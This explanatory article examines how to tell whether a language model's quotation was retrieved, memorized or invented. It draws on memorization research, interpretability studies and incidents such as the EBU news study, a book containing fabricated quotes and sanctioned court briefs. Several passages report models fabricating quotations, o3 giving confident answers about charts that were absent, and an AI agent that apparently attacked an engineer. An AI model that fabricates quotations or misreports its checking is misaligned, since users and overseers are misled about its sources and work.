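# How to tell whether a language model's exact quotation was retrieved, memorized or made up

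## Four ways a model can come to produce a quotation

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. When it produces a quotation, it may be copying a document it has just opened or reproducing a text it was trained on. It may also be generating plausible wording, which may or may not match what someone actually wrote. Most of the tests for telling these origins apart come from research on memorization, the retention of particular training texts in a model.

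On 29 May 2025 the BBC asked Perplexity, an AI search assistant, why refuse collectors in Birmingham had gone on strike. Under the heading "Key Quotes", the answer quoted Sharon Graham, general secretary of the trade union Unite, as saying that its members "cannot withstand drastic pay reductions of up to £8,000 without any compensation". The speaker and the sum are right, but in the linked BBC article Graham speaks of "savage pay cuts of up to £8,000 with no mitigation". A second quotation under the same heading, attributed to a city council spokesperson, matches nothing in its linked article, and the BBC could not find it anywhere else.

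The case comes from the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) study *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), in which 22 public broadcasters checked how four assistants answered questions about the news. The EBU and BBC found significant errors in the quotations in 12% of the 1,053 answers that contained direct quotations. A reader can't spot the problem with the Birmingham sentences from their wording and has to open the links to find it. Even if the answer had contained Graham's exact words, the reader could not have told whether Perplexity had copied them from the article, reproduced them from training, or produced them by chance.

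### Tokens, weights and the context window

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or parts of words. Fifty tokens are roughly 37 English words, according to *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026). At that ratio, the sentence that Perplexity gave Graham is about 20 tokens long.

Training adjusts the model's weights, typically billions of numbers, so that the model predicts its training texts better. A text leaves a trace in the weights only to the extent that it changed them, and is not stored there as a file. The context window is separate from the weights and contains all the text the model processes as it writes, including the user's prompt, uploaded files, search results and the answer so far.

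The model uses its weights and the text in its context window to compute a probability for every possible next token. Under greedy decoding, the software always picks the most probable token, so the same context produces the same answer. Under sampling, it picks a token at random, weighted by probability and often from only the most likely ones, so the same question can produce a genuine quotation one time and an altered one the next.

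### Retrieval, memorization and confabulation

Retrieval means copying a quotation from text in the context window. The best current models do this almost without error. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, gave fourteen models sections of four medical guidelines and told them to support every claim with words copied exactly from those sections. Gemini 3.8 Flash matched the source character for character in all its quotations, and Claude Opus 5 did so in 99.5%. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, did so in 44.8%, or 69.0% once the researchers allowed for formatting differences and marked omissions. A garbled quotation may therefore come from a model that had the source in its context window.

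Memorization is the encoding of a particular training text in a model's weights. According to *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026), a model gives a memorized text a far higher probability than it gives comparable text outside its training data. The opening of the first Harry Potter novel is a standard example. Given the sentence about Mr. and Mrs. Dursley up to "perfectly normal", many models continue with "thank you very much". Researchers distinguish memorization from extraction, which is getting a model to output a memorized text, because a text can be in the weights even if no practical prompt produces it.

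Older usage was looser. Under some of the definitions collected in *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models* (Satvaty, Verberne and Turkmen, 2024), any training string that a prompt can elicit is memorized, whatever its length. The survey warns, however, that very short outputs may not count as memorization.

A model confabulates when it produces plausible wording with no source text behind it, either in the context window or in memory. Sometimes the wording matches a real text because that text was predictable, which is a lucky reconstruction. A Stanford AI Lab post on the paper *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) describes an example from Pythia 6.9B, a research model with public training data. Given the start of a list of liver-test abbreviations, the model completed the passage word for word, though the passage occurs only once in the training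 data. A checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) from before training reached the passage produced the same words, so the model could produce them without having seen the passage.

*Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (Prashanth, Deng and colleagues, 2024) describes the same effect in number sequences that count upward and in phrases that repeat. It classes this reconstruction as a kind of memorization, alongside the recitation of heavily duplicated texts and the recollection of rarer ones. Under the stricter definition from Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, reconstruction is not memorization, because a similar sequence the model never saw would be just as probable.

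An invented quotation is a confabulation presented as the words of someone who never wrote or said them. The council spokesperson's sentence appears to be one. Newer models still fabricate material, at least in the related task of citing papers. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) reports that 35.3% of responses from the five models released in 2026 contained a fabricated reference. Across all the models, the rate ranged from 10.2% to 98.4%.

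A lucky reconstruction and an invented quotation may be the same event inside the model. In both, the model composes likely words. The difference lies outside the model, in whether anyone had already written those words. The term "confabulation" therefore covers both, and inspecting the model alone could not tell them apart.

A single sentence can also combine these routes. Perplexity's version keeps Graham's "of up to £8,000" but changes "savage pay cuts" to "drastic pay reductions". If the article was in the context window, as the link suggests, the model copied part of the sentence and composed the rest. Ordinary fluency can also fill gaps in what a model has memorized. In the Dursley sentence, the Stanford researchers found that "thank" depends on the characters' names in the prompt, but "much" depends only on the "thank" and "very" just before it.

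Mixing has already caused a dispute over evidence. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026), Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues prompted models with plot summaries of book passages and counted every run of five or more words that matched the book. They discarded five-word runs that also appeared in the summary. Cooper objects that a model can still build a match from words scattered through the summary. In Cooper's invented example, a summary mentions Frodo, his companion Sam and a walk down to the marsh, and the model writes "Frodo and Sam went down to the marsh". Eight words match the imaginary book, but the prompt supplied nearly all the material. The objection is strong for short matches but, as Cooper grants, not for a run of 200 words.

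How a model produced a quotation matters for honesty because quotation marks present the words as exact. A toolkit that the EBU and BBC drew from their study points out that attributing exact words to a speaker carries legal liability and raises a much higher expectation of exactness than a paraphrase does. For copyright, Lemley and Cooper (2026) explain in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* that a model whose weights contain a copy of a work, in the legal sense, may infringe even if nobody ever asks it for the text. A model that only assembles the words on request probably does not infringe, although its output may. For oversight, knowing how the quotation was produced helps show what needs repair. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026), a study of an AI agent in regular operation, traces all four documented fabrications to stray error logs, old alerts and unlabelled summaries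 that the surrounding software had put into the context window.

### How probable is an exact match?

Let p be a prefix, the opening of a passage, and let y₁, y₂, …, yₙ be the n tokens of the suffix that follows it. The generation probability, the chance that the model writes exactly this suffix after this prefix, is a product over the tokens:

P(y₁ … yₙ | p) = P(y₁ | p) × P(y₂ | p, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | p, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

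Each factor is the probability of one token, given the prefix and the suffix tokens before it. If the model gives each correct token a probability of 0.5, a suffix of 20 tokens, about the length of the Graham sentence, has a probability of 0.5²⁰, or about one in a million. At 0.9 per token, the probability is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. A modest difference in how predictable each token is thus changes the suffix's probability by a factor of more than 100,000.

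The total probability also falls as the quotation gets longer. At 50 tokens, a probability of 0.9 per token gives a total of about 0.5%, and 0.5 per token gives less than one in a thousand trillion. A single unlikely token can also lower the total sharply. If 19 of 20 tokens have a probability of 0.9 and the last, say an unusual surname, has a probability of 0.001, the total falls from 12% to about one in 7,400. Rare names and unusual phrases are therefore better evidence than conventional sentences, provided the prompt did not supply them.

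These figures describe sampling. If every token of a 20-token suffix is the most likely one, with probability 0.5, greedy decoding produces the suffix every time, although sampling would produce it about once in a million attempts. An exact match under greedy decoding therefore does not show how much probability the model assigned to the text.

An exact match is stronger evidence of memorization when the text is long and hard to predict. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues measured this with OLMo 2 32B, a model with public training data. They gave it the first 50 tokens of Wikipedia passages and used greedy decoding. It wrote the next 10 tokens exactly for 7.54% of passages from the training data and about 1.84% of passages from entries dated after training ended, so roughly a quarter of the apparent memorization could be text the model predicted without having memorized it. When the continuation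 was 50 tokens long, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%, and the 0.04% came from a single passage that turned out to overlap with the training data.

Fifty tokens is also the minimum length researchers usually require to claim extraction from a match alone. Many quotations that people care about are much shorter. The hockey player Wayne Gretzky's "You miss 100% of the shots you don't take" has 17 tokens, as counted by Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues. An exact match that short is not enough to show extraction without other evidence.

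### Which question to ask first

The easiest check is to search the named source for the words. It needs only the model's output and the source, and it catches altered and misattributed quotations as well as invented ones. A failed search doesn't prove that the model invented the words, which may come from an interview that nobody transcribed or from someone else's mistake. ChatGPT quoted Justin Trudeau, then Canada's prime minister, as denouncing a "stupid trade war". His actual words were "It's a very stupid thing to do", but several news outlets had reported that he called the trade war stupid, and the evaluator thought the error probably came from them. Such copying may be uncommon, since models in the biomedical study that fabricated a reference rarely repeated fabrications already circulating in the literature.

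If the words are genuine, the next question is whether they were in the context window. The surrounding software's tool log, which records each search or file read and the text it returned, can show this. The prompt needs checking too. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues used an automated search to find odd strings of characters that would make Llama 2 13B likely to write a chosen sentence. The search succeeded for the Gretzky line and for a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the model was trained. The string it found for Brunson's remark contained many of the same words.

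It makes sense to compare the probability the model gave the words with that of comparable unseen text only after establishing that the words were absent from the context window, because text in the window raises the probability of a copy whether or not the model has memorized it. When the same researchers told the chat version of OLMo 2 to repeat passages supplied in the prompt, it reproduced word for word 70.1% of those from its training data and 70.6% of those it had never seen.

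If the quotation did not come from the context window, and the model reproduces clearly more of the text than of matched controls (unseen texts as similar to it as possible), that supports memorization. If the model does not reproduce more, the result is inconclusive, because another prompt might still bring the text out. Showing that the model reconstructed the text by luck requires either a training collection that lacks the text or a version of the model from before it was trained on the text.

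How well someone can determine where a quotation came from depends on what they can access. A chatbot's user usually has the output and perhaps some links. If a model's weights are public, anyone can compute the probability it assigns to a quotation, but few developers publish their training data, and usually only the service's operator has complete logs.

| Route | Evidence it leaves | Access the test needs |
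|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | The same words in the prompt, a file or a tool result | Logs; weights as well, to test whether the model used that text |
| Memorization | A much higher probability than comparable unseen text, with the words absent from the context window | Probabilities, or output alone if the match is long enough; logs; training data to confirm that the text was there |
| Lucky reconstruction | A match that also appears when the model has never seen the text | Training data, and the weights of a model trained without the text |
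| Invented quotation | No match in the named source or in anything else by the supposed author | Output only, plus the source |

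## Invented quotations in a published book and in court papers

In May 2026 the writer and documentary director Steven Rosenbaum published *The Future of Truth*, a book about AI and reality. A chapter on AI and lies credits the technology journalist Kara Swisher with a passage that begins "The most sophisticated A.I. language model is like a mirror". Swisher told the *New York Times* that she "never said that", according to FlowingData's *Book about future of truth contains generated quotes* (2026).

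The newspaper's enquiry had started with a different passage, a remark by an unnamed researcher at DARPA, the US military's research agency, for which *Times* media reporter Benjamin Mullin wanted a source. The *Times* found more than half a dozen fake or misattributed quotations in the sections of the book it reviewed. Rosenbaum admitted to "a handful", according to the newspaper's report, which also appeared in the Miami Herald as *Book on Truth in the Age of AI Contains Quotes Made Up*. The count later reached 26, according to Rosenbaum's (2026) essay for *Fortune*, *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm*.

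Northeastern University's *Book publishing's AI panic is here and nobody knows what to do* reports that Rosenbaum told the *Times* he had used ChatGPT and Claude during research, writing and editing. In the *Fortune* essay, he says he used them to organize research, summarize documents and refine language, and that he disclosed this in the acknowledgments. The manuscript went through five rounds of editing and more than 4,000 tracked changes. Early on, the AI errors were easy to catch: dead links, false document identifiers and quotations with no source. By his account, the errors that survived were among those that read cleanly. He accepts responsibility for missing them.

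That is a believable account of how proofreading fails. As with the Birmingham quotations, nothing in the wording of the Swisher passage showed that it was invented, so someone had to open the source or ask Swisher to find out.

Rosenbaum also says that the AI "fixed" some quotations during editing. If so, the 26 may include real quotations that were altered, which can be corrected from the original, as well as invented ones that have no original. Comparing successive drafts could help distinguish them. If a quotation is right in an early draft and wrong in a later one, it was altered in editing. If it was wrong when it first appeared, the error probably came from the research.

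The essay contains a smaller example of the attribution problem. Rosenbaum asked ChatGPT to clarify OpenAI's position on truth and printed the reply as a quotation from "ChatGPT, OpenAI". The quotation may match the chatbot's reply exactly, but it is not a statement by the company.

### A correction that removed only the quotation marks

In *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al.*, Vice Chancellor Lori Will (2026) described false quotations in a brief filed in the Delaware Court of Chancery. The dispute was over advancement, the payment of someone's legal costs while a case is still running. The plaintiffs filed the brief on 22 January 2026, and five days later the defendants told the court that it contained fictitious citations, fabricated quotations and legal propositions that the cited cases did not support. The next day the plaintiffs' attorney admitted using a generative AI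 tool to revise the text and failing to verify the citations, and blamed an oversight in a paralegal's review.

The attorney filed a corrected brief the same day. It no longer had quotation marks around the false statements of law, but it kept the statements. One of them attributed a principle about the personal financial stakes of fiduciaries, people whom the law obliges to act in another's interest, to *Perconti v. Thornton Oil Corp.*, a real 2002 decision. Will found that *Perconti* does not contain that idea and concerns the use of corporate funds for personal benefit. The attorney meanwhile insisted that the authorities were real and supported the argument, and accused the other side of seeking a "litigation advantage".

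In July, Will ordered the attorney and the firm, Richards, Layton & Finger, to show why the court should not sanction them. Law360's *Richards Layton Apologizes For AI Errors In Chancery Case* reports that both apologized and asked not to be sanctioned. In November, the court fined the attorney, but not the firm, $2,500 for failing to verify the brief, according to Bureau of AI's incident register, *Delaware Chancery Court fined a Richards Layton & Finger attorney $2,500* (2026).

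An automatic check that looks up quoted words would have flagged the first brief but passed the second, because the second no longer had quotation marks around those words. The second brief's claims about what the courts had decided were just as wrong as the first's.

Courts worldwide have issued more than 2,000 decisions involving material fabricated by AI, according to *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026), which takes the count from a database kept by Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris. Most of these decisions involve people representing themselves. Charlotin explains in *AI Hallucination Cases* that the typical entry is a fake citation, so the figure is not a count of invented quotations. He also explains that the database does not attempt to cover every use of AI in court filings. It omits errors that no judge noticed or wrote about.

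### False quotations when the source is available

A case at the technology news site Ars Technica suggests that a model can invent quotations even when it can read the source. On 13 February 2026 the site published an article about an AI agent that had apparently posted an attack on an engineer, Scott Shambaugh. According to Futurism's *Drawing Lines*, Shambaugh pointed out that he had never said the words the article attributed to him. Two days later Ars Technica's *Editor's Note* (2026) retracted the article and confirmed that an AI tool had generated the quotations. The site later dismissed the reporter responsible.

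The reporter said he had been working with a fever and had tried an experimental tool, based on Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, to "extract relevant verbatim source material", according to Briefly's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI Controversy Involving Fabricated Quotes*. By his account, then, the false quotations came from an attempt to copy exact text. A summary in the OECD's incident database, *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI-Generated Fabricated Quotes Published* (2026), lists ChatGPT as a second tool. One would need the logs to learn which program wrote the sentences and whether it had Shambaugh's own text in its context window.

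Two studies by broadcasters suggest how often this happens in ordinary use. For the first, published in February 2025, the BBC lifted the technical blocks that normally keep AI companies off its website. In December 2024 its staff asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 100 questions about the news, and BBC journalists compared the answers with the articles. The BBC reported that 13% of the quotations attributed to its articles were altered or did not appear in the article cited.

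The second is the EBU study that recorded the Birmingham quotation. It extended the design to 18 countries and 14 languages and collected answers in May and June 2025. It found significant quotation errors in 12% of answers. That figure is only weakly comparable with the BBC's 13%, which is a share of quotations and comes from a different set of questions and languages. Both rounds are too old to measure how current models perform.

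The studies also don't explain the errors. The evaluators saw the answers and the links, but a link is weak evidence that the model received the article's full text. The test with medical guidelines showed that copying is no longer hard for the best models, but the researchers in that test supplied the right sections and demanded exact words. An assistant first has to find the article, and it may receive only an excerpt. It may then paraphrase the text and put the paraphrase in quotation marks.

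Legal research products have a similar problem, even though they search a database of real cases before answering. In a 2025 article, Varun Magesh and colleagues found that these products hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33% (cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations*, 2026). Those rates include wrong statements of law and citations that don't support the claim, so the share of bad quotations alone would be lower.

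### What a tool log has to record

A language model cannot open a web page by itself. It writes a request in a fixed format, naming a tool and giving a query or an address. The surrounding software carries out the request and adds the result to the other text in the model's context window. A tool log can show where a quotation came from if it records enough of this exchange.

If an assistant attributes a sentence to a minister and links to a newspaper article, the log should include the model's exact query, which shows whether the model was searching for that statement or for something else. The log should also include the page's final address, because websites often redirect requests, and the time the page was retrieved. Newspapers correct articles after publication, so a quotation that doesn't match the page today may have matched an earlier version.

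For the same reason, the log has to store the returned text, not just a link to it. A cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the stored text, can reveal later changes because the altered text will no longer match it.

Logs are most likely to lack a record of what the software cut. If a page is too long, the software may pass on only the beginning or a few sentences around the search terms. If the model received only the first two paragraphs and the quotation is in the ninth, the model could not have copied it from that page, even though the stored page contains it. Some tools have a second, smaller model summarize the page and pass on only the summary, so the main model may see only a paraphrase of the original wording. Unlabelled summaries were among the causes of the four fabrications in *When Errors Become Narratives*. A good log therefore keeps both the text that the tool fetched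 and the text that entered the context window, together with the user's prompt and any uploaded files.

If a passage is missing from such a record, the model did not retrieve it. If the passage is there, the model may have retrieved it, but it may also have recited it from memory even though the text was in its context window.

In *Leiske*, the court had to ask for this kind of information more than five months after the filing. Will's July order required the attorney to supply a sworn timeline covering how and when the AI tool was used, who typed the prompts and how the output got into the brief. A log would have recorded most of those facts in January, but not what the humans checked.

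Asking a model whether it checked a quotation is no substitute for a log of its searches. If a chatbot writes "I checked the article and the quotation is accurate", it produced that sentence the same way it produced the quotation, by predicting likely tokens. The statement may be true, but helpful answers to requests for a source very often contain a sentence like it, so the model can produce one whether or not it searched.

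In *Introducing GPT-5* (August 2025), OpenAI described a test that isolates this problem. Its researchers removed all the images from the prompts in CharXiv, a set of questions about charts from scientific papers, so the right response was to point out that there was no chart. OpenAI's o3 model instead gave confident answers about the missing images 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for the newer GPT-5.

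The test concerned charts, not quotations, and both models are now old. The improvement also suggests that training can greatly reduce the behaviour. Still, because the researchers knew there was no chart, the test is unusually clean evidence that a specific answer, worded as if read off a chart, does not show that a chart was there. At 9%, a user would still have to check the log to find out about a particular answer.

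### Checking a quotation step by step

Given a log, software can do most of the checking. The procedure has four steps.

1. **Normalize.** Convert the quotation and the logged text to a common form, with the same style of quotation marks, dashes, spaces and capitals. Keep the originals, because normalizing can hide a real difference. If the quotation contains an ellipsis, split it there and check that the pieces occur in the same document in the same order.
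2. **Search the logged text.** Look for the normalized quotation, word for word, in everything that entered the context window. If it is there, record the document and the position.
3. **Align near matches.** If there is no exact match, find the stretch of logged text that needs the fewest changes to become the quotation, and list the changes.
4. **Search outside.** If nothing in the log comes close, look in the named source itself, then in other collections that might contain the words.

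Normalization, which ignores some differences between a quotation and its source, raised Claude Haiku 4.5's score by about 24 percentage points in the medical-guideline test. Anyone who reports an error rate for quotations should therefore say which differences they ignored.

The third step uses edit distance, the smallest number of words that one must replace, insert or delete to turn one text into another. Call the words of the quotation q₁ … qₘ and those of the logged text s₁ … sₙ. Let D(i, j) be the smallest number of edits between the first i words of the quotation and any stretch of the log that ends at word j. Then D(0, j) = 0, because a match may begin anywhere in the log, and D(i, 0) = i. Every other value follows from its neighbours:

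D(i, j) = min{ D(i−1, j−1) + c, D(i−1, j) + 1, D(i, j−1) + 1 }

Here c is 0 if the words qᵢ and sⱼ are the same and 1 if they differ. The smallest D(m, j) over all positions j identifies the closest passage, and tracing the calculation back shows which words changed.

Suppose an assistant opens a page containing Abraham Lincoln's Gettysburg Address and then quotes Lincoln as saying that "our fathers brought forth upon this continent a new nation". The logged page has "our fathers brought forth on this continent, a new nation". Normalizing removes the comma, but the exact search still fails because the quotation has "upon" where the page has "on". In the alignment, D stays at 0 through the first four words, rises to 1 at "upon", and stays at 1 to the end. One word in ten differs, and the software can report which one.

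The quotation's "upon this continent" is Lincoln's wording, but it doesn't match the page the model linked to. Lincoln wrote out several copies of the speech, and an outside search found "upon this continent" in the ones he gave to his secretaries, John Nicolay and John Hay. The page in the log follows the later Bliss copy, which has "on" and which most modern reprints use. The model may have recited another version from memory, or it may have changed "on" to "upon" and matched a genuine variant by luck. We can't tell which from the output alone.

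Few quotations exist in five manuscripts. For a sentence from an interview, the same result in step three would normally mean a misquotation. Perplexity's version of Sharon Graham's statement is a clearer case of misquotation. Five of its last ten words, starting from "drastic pay reductions", differ from those in the article. The alignment would still find the right passage, because both versions contain "of up to £8,000", and a reviewer could see from the five changed words that the text in quotation marks is a paraphrase.

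An error with a low edit distance can still be harmful. Replacing "may" with "must" in a court's judgment is one edit, and so is dropping "not". Software can sort quotations into exact, close and absent, but a person should read the close ones.

A failed outside search is stronger evidence of invention when the collection searched is more complete. In Will's (2025) earlier decision *Daniel Jaiyong An v. Archblock, Inc.*, a litigant's motion contained quotations that did not appear in the cases it cited. The law firm Skadden's *Robo-Counsel* (2025) describes how the court searched Westlaw, a commercial database of American law, and found the words in no federal or state decision. That is close to proof of invention, because such a database should contain any sentence from a judicial opinion. No comparable collection exists for what journalists have said, so Swisher's own denial was better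 evidence than any search.

### Letting software copy the words

Most copying errors can be avoided if the model doesn't have to retype the passages it quotes. Anthropic has offered developers a feature that works this way, called Citations, since January 2025. The developer supplies the documents, and the software divides them into sentences or other numbered pieces. When the model makes a claim, it points to the pieces that support it, and the software inserts their text. The inserted text matches the document word for word, although the model can still point to the wrong passage.

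The guarantee covers only the passages that the software inserts. If the model types a quotation in its own prose, that quotation still needs checking. The software also copies any mistakes in the document, such as a scanning error in an old PDF or a remark that a newspaper misreported. ChatGPT's "stupid trade war" quotation probably began as news outlets' own wording, and if the model had pointed to one of their articles, the software would have copied that wording exactly.

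The larger problem is that a genuine quotation may not support the claim it is cited for. A citation feature could have placed a real paragraph of *Perconti* next to the plaintiffs' principle about fiduciaries, and the principle would still have had no basis in the case. With the real paragraph in view, a reader could have noticed the mismatch, but only by reading it, which is the step that failed in January.

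### What quotation marks assert

An invented quotation is a matter of honesty as well as accuracy, because quotation marks add a claim to the sentence. In *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine* (1991), a libel case about altered quotations in a magazine profile, the US Supreme Court observed that quotation marks generally indicate to the reader that a passage reproduces the speaker's words verbatim. A writer who makes that claim needs to have checked the words or to know them reliably.

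A model that composes a likely sentence and puts quotation marks around it has neither basis. On this view, the quotation misrepresents its grounds in the same way whether or not the wording happens to be correct. This is one reason to care about how a quotation was produced even when a search confirms the wording.

One objection is that people often quote proverbs, film lines and passages from *Hamlet* from memory, and nobody calls them dishonest for getting a word wrong. *Masson* partly supports this objection. The Court recognized that journalists often reconstruct speech from notes, and held that even a deliberate change of wording counts as a knowing falsehood in libel law only if it materially changes the meaning, which writing "upon" for "on" would not do.

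The reply is a good objection to a rule that every quotation must be looked up. A model that gives the opening of the Gettysburg Address without a search is reciting from memory, as an educated person would, and will very likely get it right, so "reliably known" belongs in the standard. The reply is a much weaker defense of the Swisher passage, because by Swisher's account there was no original quotation to misremember.

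People often signal doubt about wording with "something like" or "I think it was", and they are expected to drop the quotation marks when they recall only the gist, though they do both imperfectly. But a model can give a famous line and an invented one with the same fluency and punctuation, leaving the reader no cue to tell them apart.

One can measure how reliably a model reproduces quotations by sorting those it offers without a source by kind and checking each one. If, to use invented numbers, 99 in 100 from famous speeches are exact but only 30 in 100 from recent interviews are, the model has good grounds for using quotation marks for speeches. For interviews, it should search first, or paraphrase and say that it is working from memory. A paraphrase needs support too, as the corrected brief in *Leiske* showed.

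People who use these systems assume that quotation marks enclose someone's exact words. Duane Morris' *Bankruptcy Court Issues First Published Opinion* describes a bankruptcy case in which a lawyer filed quotations that the court could not find in the cited decisions or anywhere else. The lawyer admitted to the judge that he had not verified the results, because he assumed that the AI would not fabricate quotes. That assumption is natural, but courts do not accept it as an excuse. In *Leiske*, Will held that a lawyer cannot delegate the duty to check to a paralegal, much less to an AI program.

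## A passage that is both in the prompt and in the training data

Suppose a user pastes the Gettysburg Address into a chatbot and asks for the sentence about the nation's founding, and the chatbot quotes it exactly. The model has almost certainly memorized the speech as well, so it may have copied the sentence from the prompt or recited it from memory.

The difference is harmless for this quotation because the words are right either way, but it matters when a document changes. If an assistant quotes a hospital's dosing guideline from memory, it will be correct until the hospital revises the guideline. After that, it may give the old dose even though the new text is in its context window. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) named this problem in *The Attribution Blind Spot*. They argue that you cannot tell reading from recall from the output alone when both would produce the same text.

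### How a model copies

Today's language models process text through a stack of layers, each with multiple attention heads. When the model is about to write a token, each head assigns the tokens already in the context window weights that add up to 1. It passes on information mainly from the tokens with the highest weights. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta that researchers often study, has 1,024 heads.

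The simplest copying mechanism is the induction head, which Olsson and colleagues identified in 2022 (cited in Lin, Li and colleagues, *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, 2026). If the context contains A followed by B, and A has just appeared again, the head makes B more likely. This takes two heads in different layers. The first records, at each token, which token came before it. The second, the induction head proper, searches those records for the current token. If the pasted speech contains "four score and seven" and the model has just written "score", the induction head finds the "and" that followed "score" in the speech and raises its probability. The mechanism also works on random strings, so it doesn't require the model to have seen the speech in training.

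Retrieval heads copy from far back in a long context. Wu and colleagues found them by hiding a short text (the "needle") in a long, irrelevant document and asking the model for it. In the definition given by Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, a head copies a token if it gives its highest weight to that same token in the needle at the moment the model writes it. The retrieval score of a head h is the share of the needle that it copies:

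Retrieval score(h) = |g_h ∩ a| / |a|

Here, a is the set of tokens in the needle, and g_h is the set of tokens that head h copied. A head that copies 15 of 20 needle tokens scores 0.75.

Only a few heads score highly. *HeadMem* (2026), a method for answering questions about long documents, relies on 16 of Llama 3.1 8B's heads. The heads that do the copying also change from one token to the next. In the same model, Lin and colleagues counted about 13 active retrieval heads per token, but 238 different ones over the whole test. They then ran each step twice, first to see which heads were copying and again with those heads switched off. Accuracy fell from 100% to zero as they switched off more heads, up to 20 at a step, although other heads partly took over.

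That is good evidence that retrieval heads do the copying when a model has no other way to get the words. It is weaker evidence about a speech that the model has memorized. A retrieval score records that a head attended to the right word and that the model wrote it. If the model would have written "Liberty" anyway, the head may have contributed nothing. The score can also miss heads that matter. Zhang, Yin and colleagues chose 32 heads by how much they attended to relevant passages while the model processed a question. Switching those off did far more damage than switching off the 32 heads with the highest retrieval scores, and the two groups had only eight heads in common.

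A head's role can also change. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes work by Li and colleagues in which "context heads" and "memory heads" switched roles after a slight change in how strongly the prompt contradicted the model's training. An active head therefore doesn't reliably show where a word came from.

### Pushing a model from copying to recall

In recall, the words so far trigger a continuation that training fixed in the weights, and the model has no source token to attend to. Much of this seems to happen in the feed-forward parts of each layer, which process each position separately.

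To study copying and recall separately, researchers usually change the prompt so that it no longer matches the training data. *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering* (2025) uses a sentence that places the Space Needle in Seattle. If the researchers change "Seattle" to "New York" and the model answers "New York", it has copied the answer from the prompt. If they replace "Seattle" with a dash, the prompt contains no sensible answer to copy, so the model has to recall one from its training.

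In January 2026 Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026), in *To Copy or Not to Copy*, reported that they could switch models from one route to the other. They wrote pairs of contexts that contained the same false answer. For Elkhorn Ridge, which is in Antarctica, one context said that records place it in the Americas. The other mentioned the Americas in a sentence about heirloom seeds. The first kind invites copying, while the second leaves the model to its memory. The researchers averaged the model's activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer, over each kind of context and subtracted one average from the other:

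v = μ(irrelevant) − μ(relevant)

While the model answered new questions, they scaled this difference, v, by a factor α and added it to the model's activations, h, giving h′ = h + αv. A positive α pushes the model towards recall and a negative α towards copying.

A push of α = −3 was enough to induce copying, whether applied at the subject of the question, at the false answer in the context or at the last token. Inducing recall required α = +30, worked only at the false answer, and made the output much less fluent. On one set of questions, that push raised the share of true answers from Gemma2-2B from almost zero to 66%. It seems to work by drawing attention away from the false answer, which lets the model give the memorized one.

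"Easier" here means that copying needed a smaller push and tolerated more variation in where the push was applied. It did not succeed more often, since the best copying rate for the same model and questions was 34%. Still, the asymmetry suggests that copying is close to the default once a passage looks relevant. The OLMo 2 experiment also suggests this, because the chat version repeated familiar and unfamiliar passages equally often, and it should have repeated the familiar ones more often if it was relying heavily on memory. Neither result settles the Gettysburg case. Farahani and colleagues tested models with one or two billion parameters on short facts, and they instructed the models to copy the answer if the context contained one.

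Forcing a model to switch between context and memory does not show that the model uses the same internal signal when left alone. Shih, Winnicki and Cao studied this question in *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (September 2026). Their prompts made a false claim with varying authority. For example, one might say that the grass is "definitely purple", and another might report this as an unverified rumor. Qwen2.5-7B followed the context on about 90% of the confident prompts and 14% of the rumors.

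The researchers first found a direction s in the activations that separates confident from tentative wording, using only prompts whose claims were true. They then took a confident and a tentative version of the same false claim, and exchanged just the part of the activations that lies along s. For the tentative prompt, the edit is

h′_L = h_L + (z_H − z_L)s, with z = s · h

where L marks the low-authority prompt and H the high-authority one. They repeated the exchange at eight layers and measured how far the answers moved. The exchange reproduced 68% of the shift in source choice in Qwen, 56% in Llama and 30% in OLMo, while random directions reproduced almost none.

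The measure adds the effect on the tentative prompt to the effect on the confident one, so a complete exchange of behavior would score 200% rather than 100%. Qwen's 68% is about a third of that. A real part of the choice between context and memory therefore depends on this signal, but most of it depends on something else.

Both experiments depend on a conflict between the prompt and the training data. The researchers can tell which source the model used because one gives "purple" and the other "green". When the pasted speech and the memorized speech both supply "Liberty", the answer doesn't show which one the model used.

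### Comparing a run with the document and a run without it

Yu and colleagues looked for a signal that doesn't require the prompt to conflict with what the model memorized. Their method, Computational Reality Monitoring, runs the model on the same task with and without a document in the context window and compares the activations.

At layer ℓ, let h_ℓ^c be the activations at the last token with the document present, and h_ℓ^0 the activations without it. Each is a list of several thousand numbers. From 100 calibration passages, the researchers find the direction v_ℓ along which the difference between the two runs varies most. For each new passage they then compute

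LTS_ℓ = ⟨h_ℓ^c − h_ℓ^0, v_ℓ⟩

The angle brackets stand for a projection, which multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. With only two numbers per list, a difference of (2, 1) and a direction of (0.6, 0.8) would give 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. Each selected layer contributes one number, which measures how far the document moved the model along that layer's main direction. A simple classifier uses these numbers and a few measures of how the output changed to predict whether the document was in the training data.

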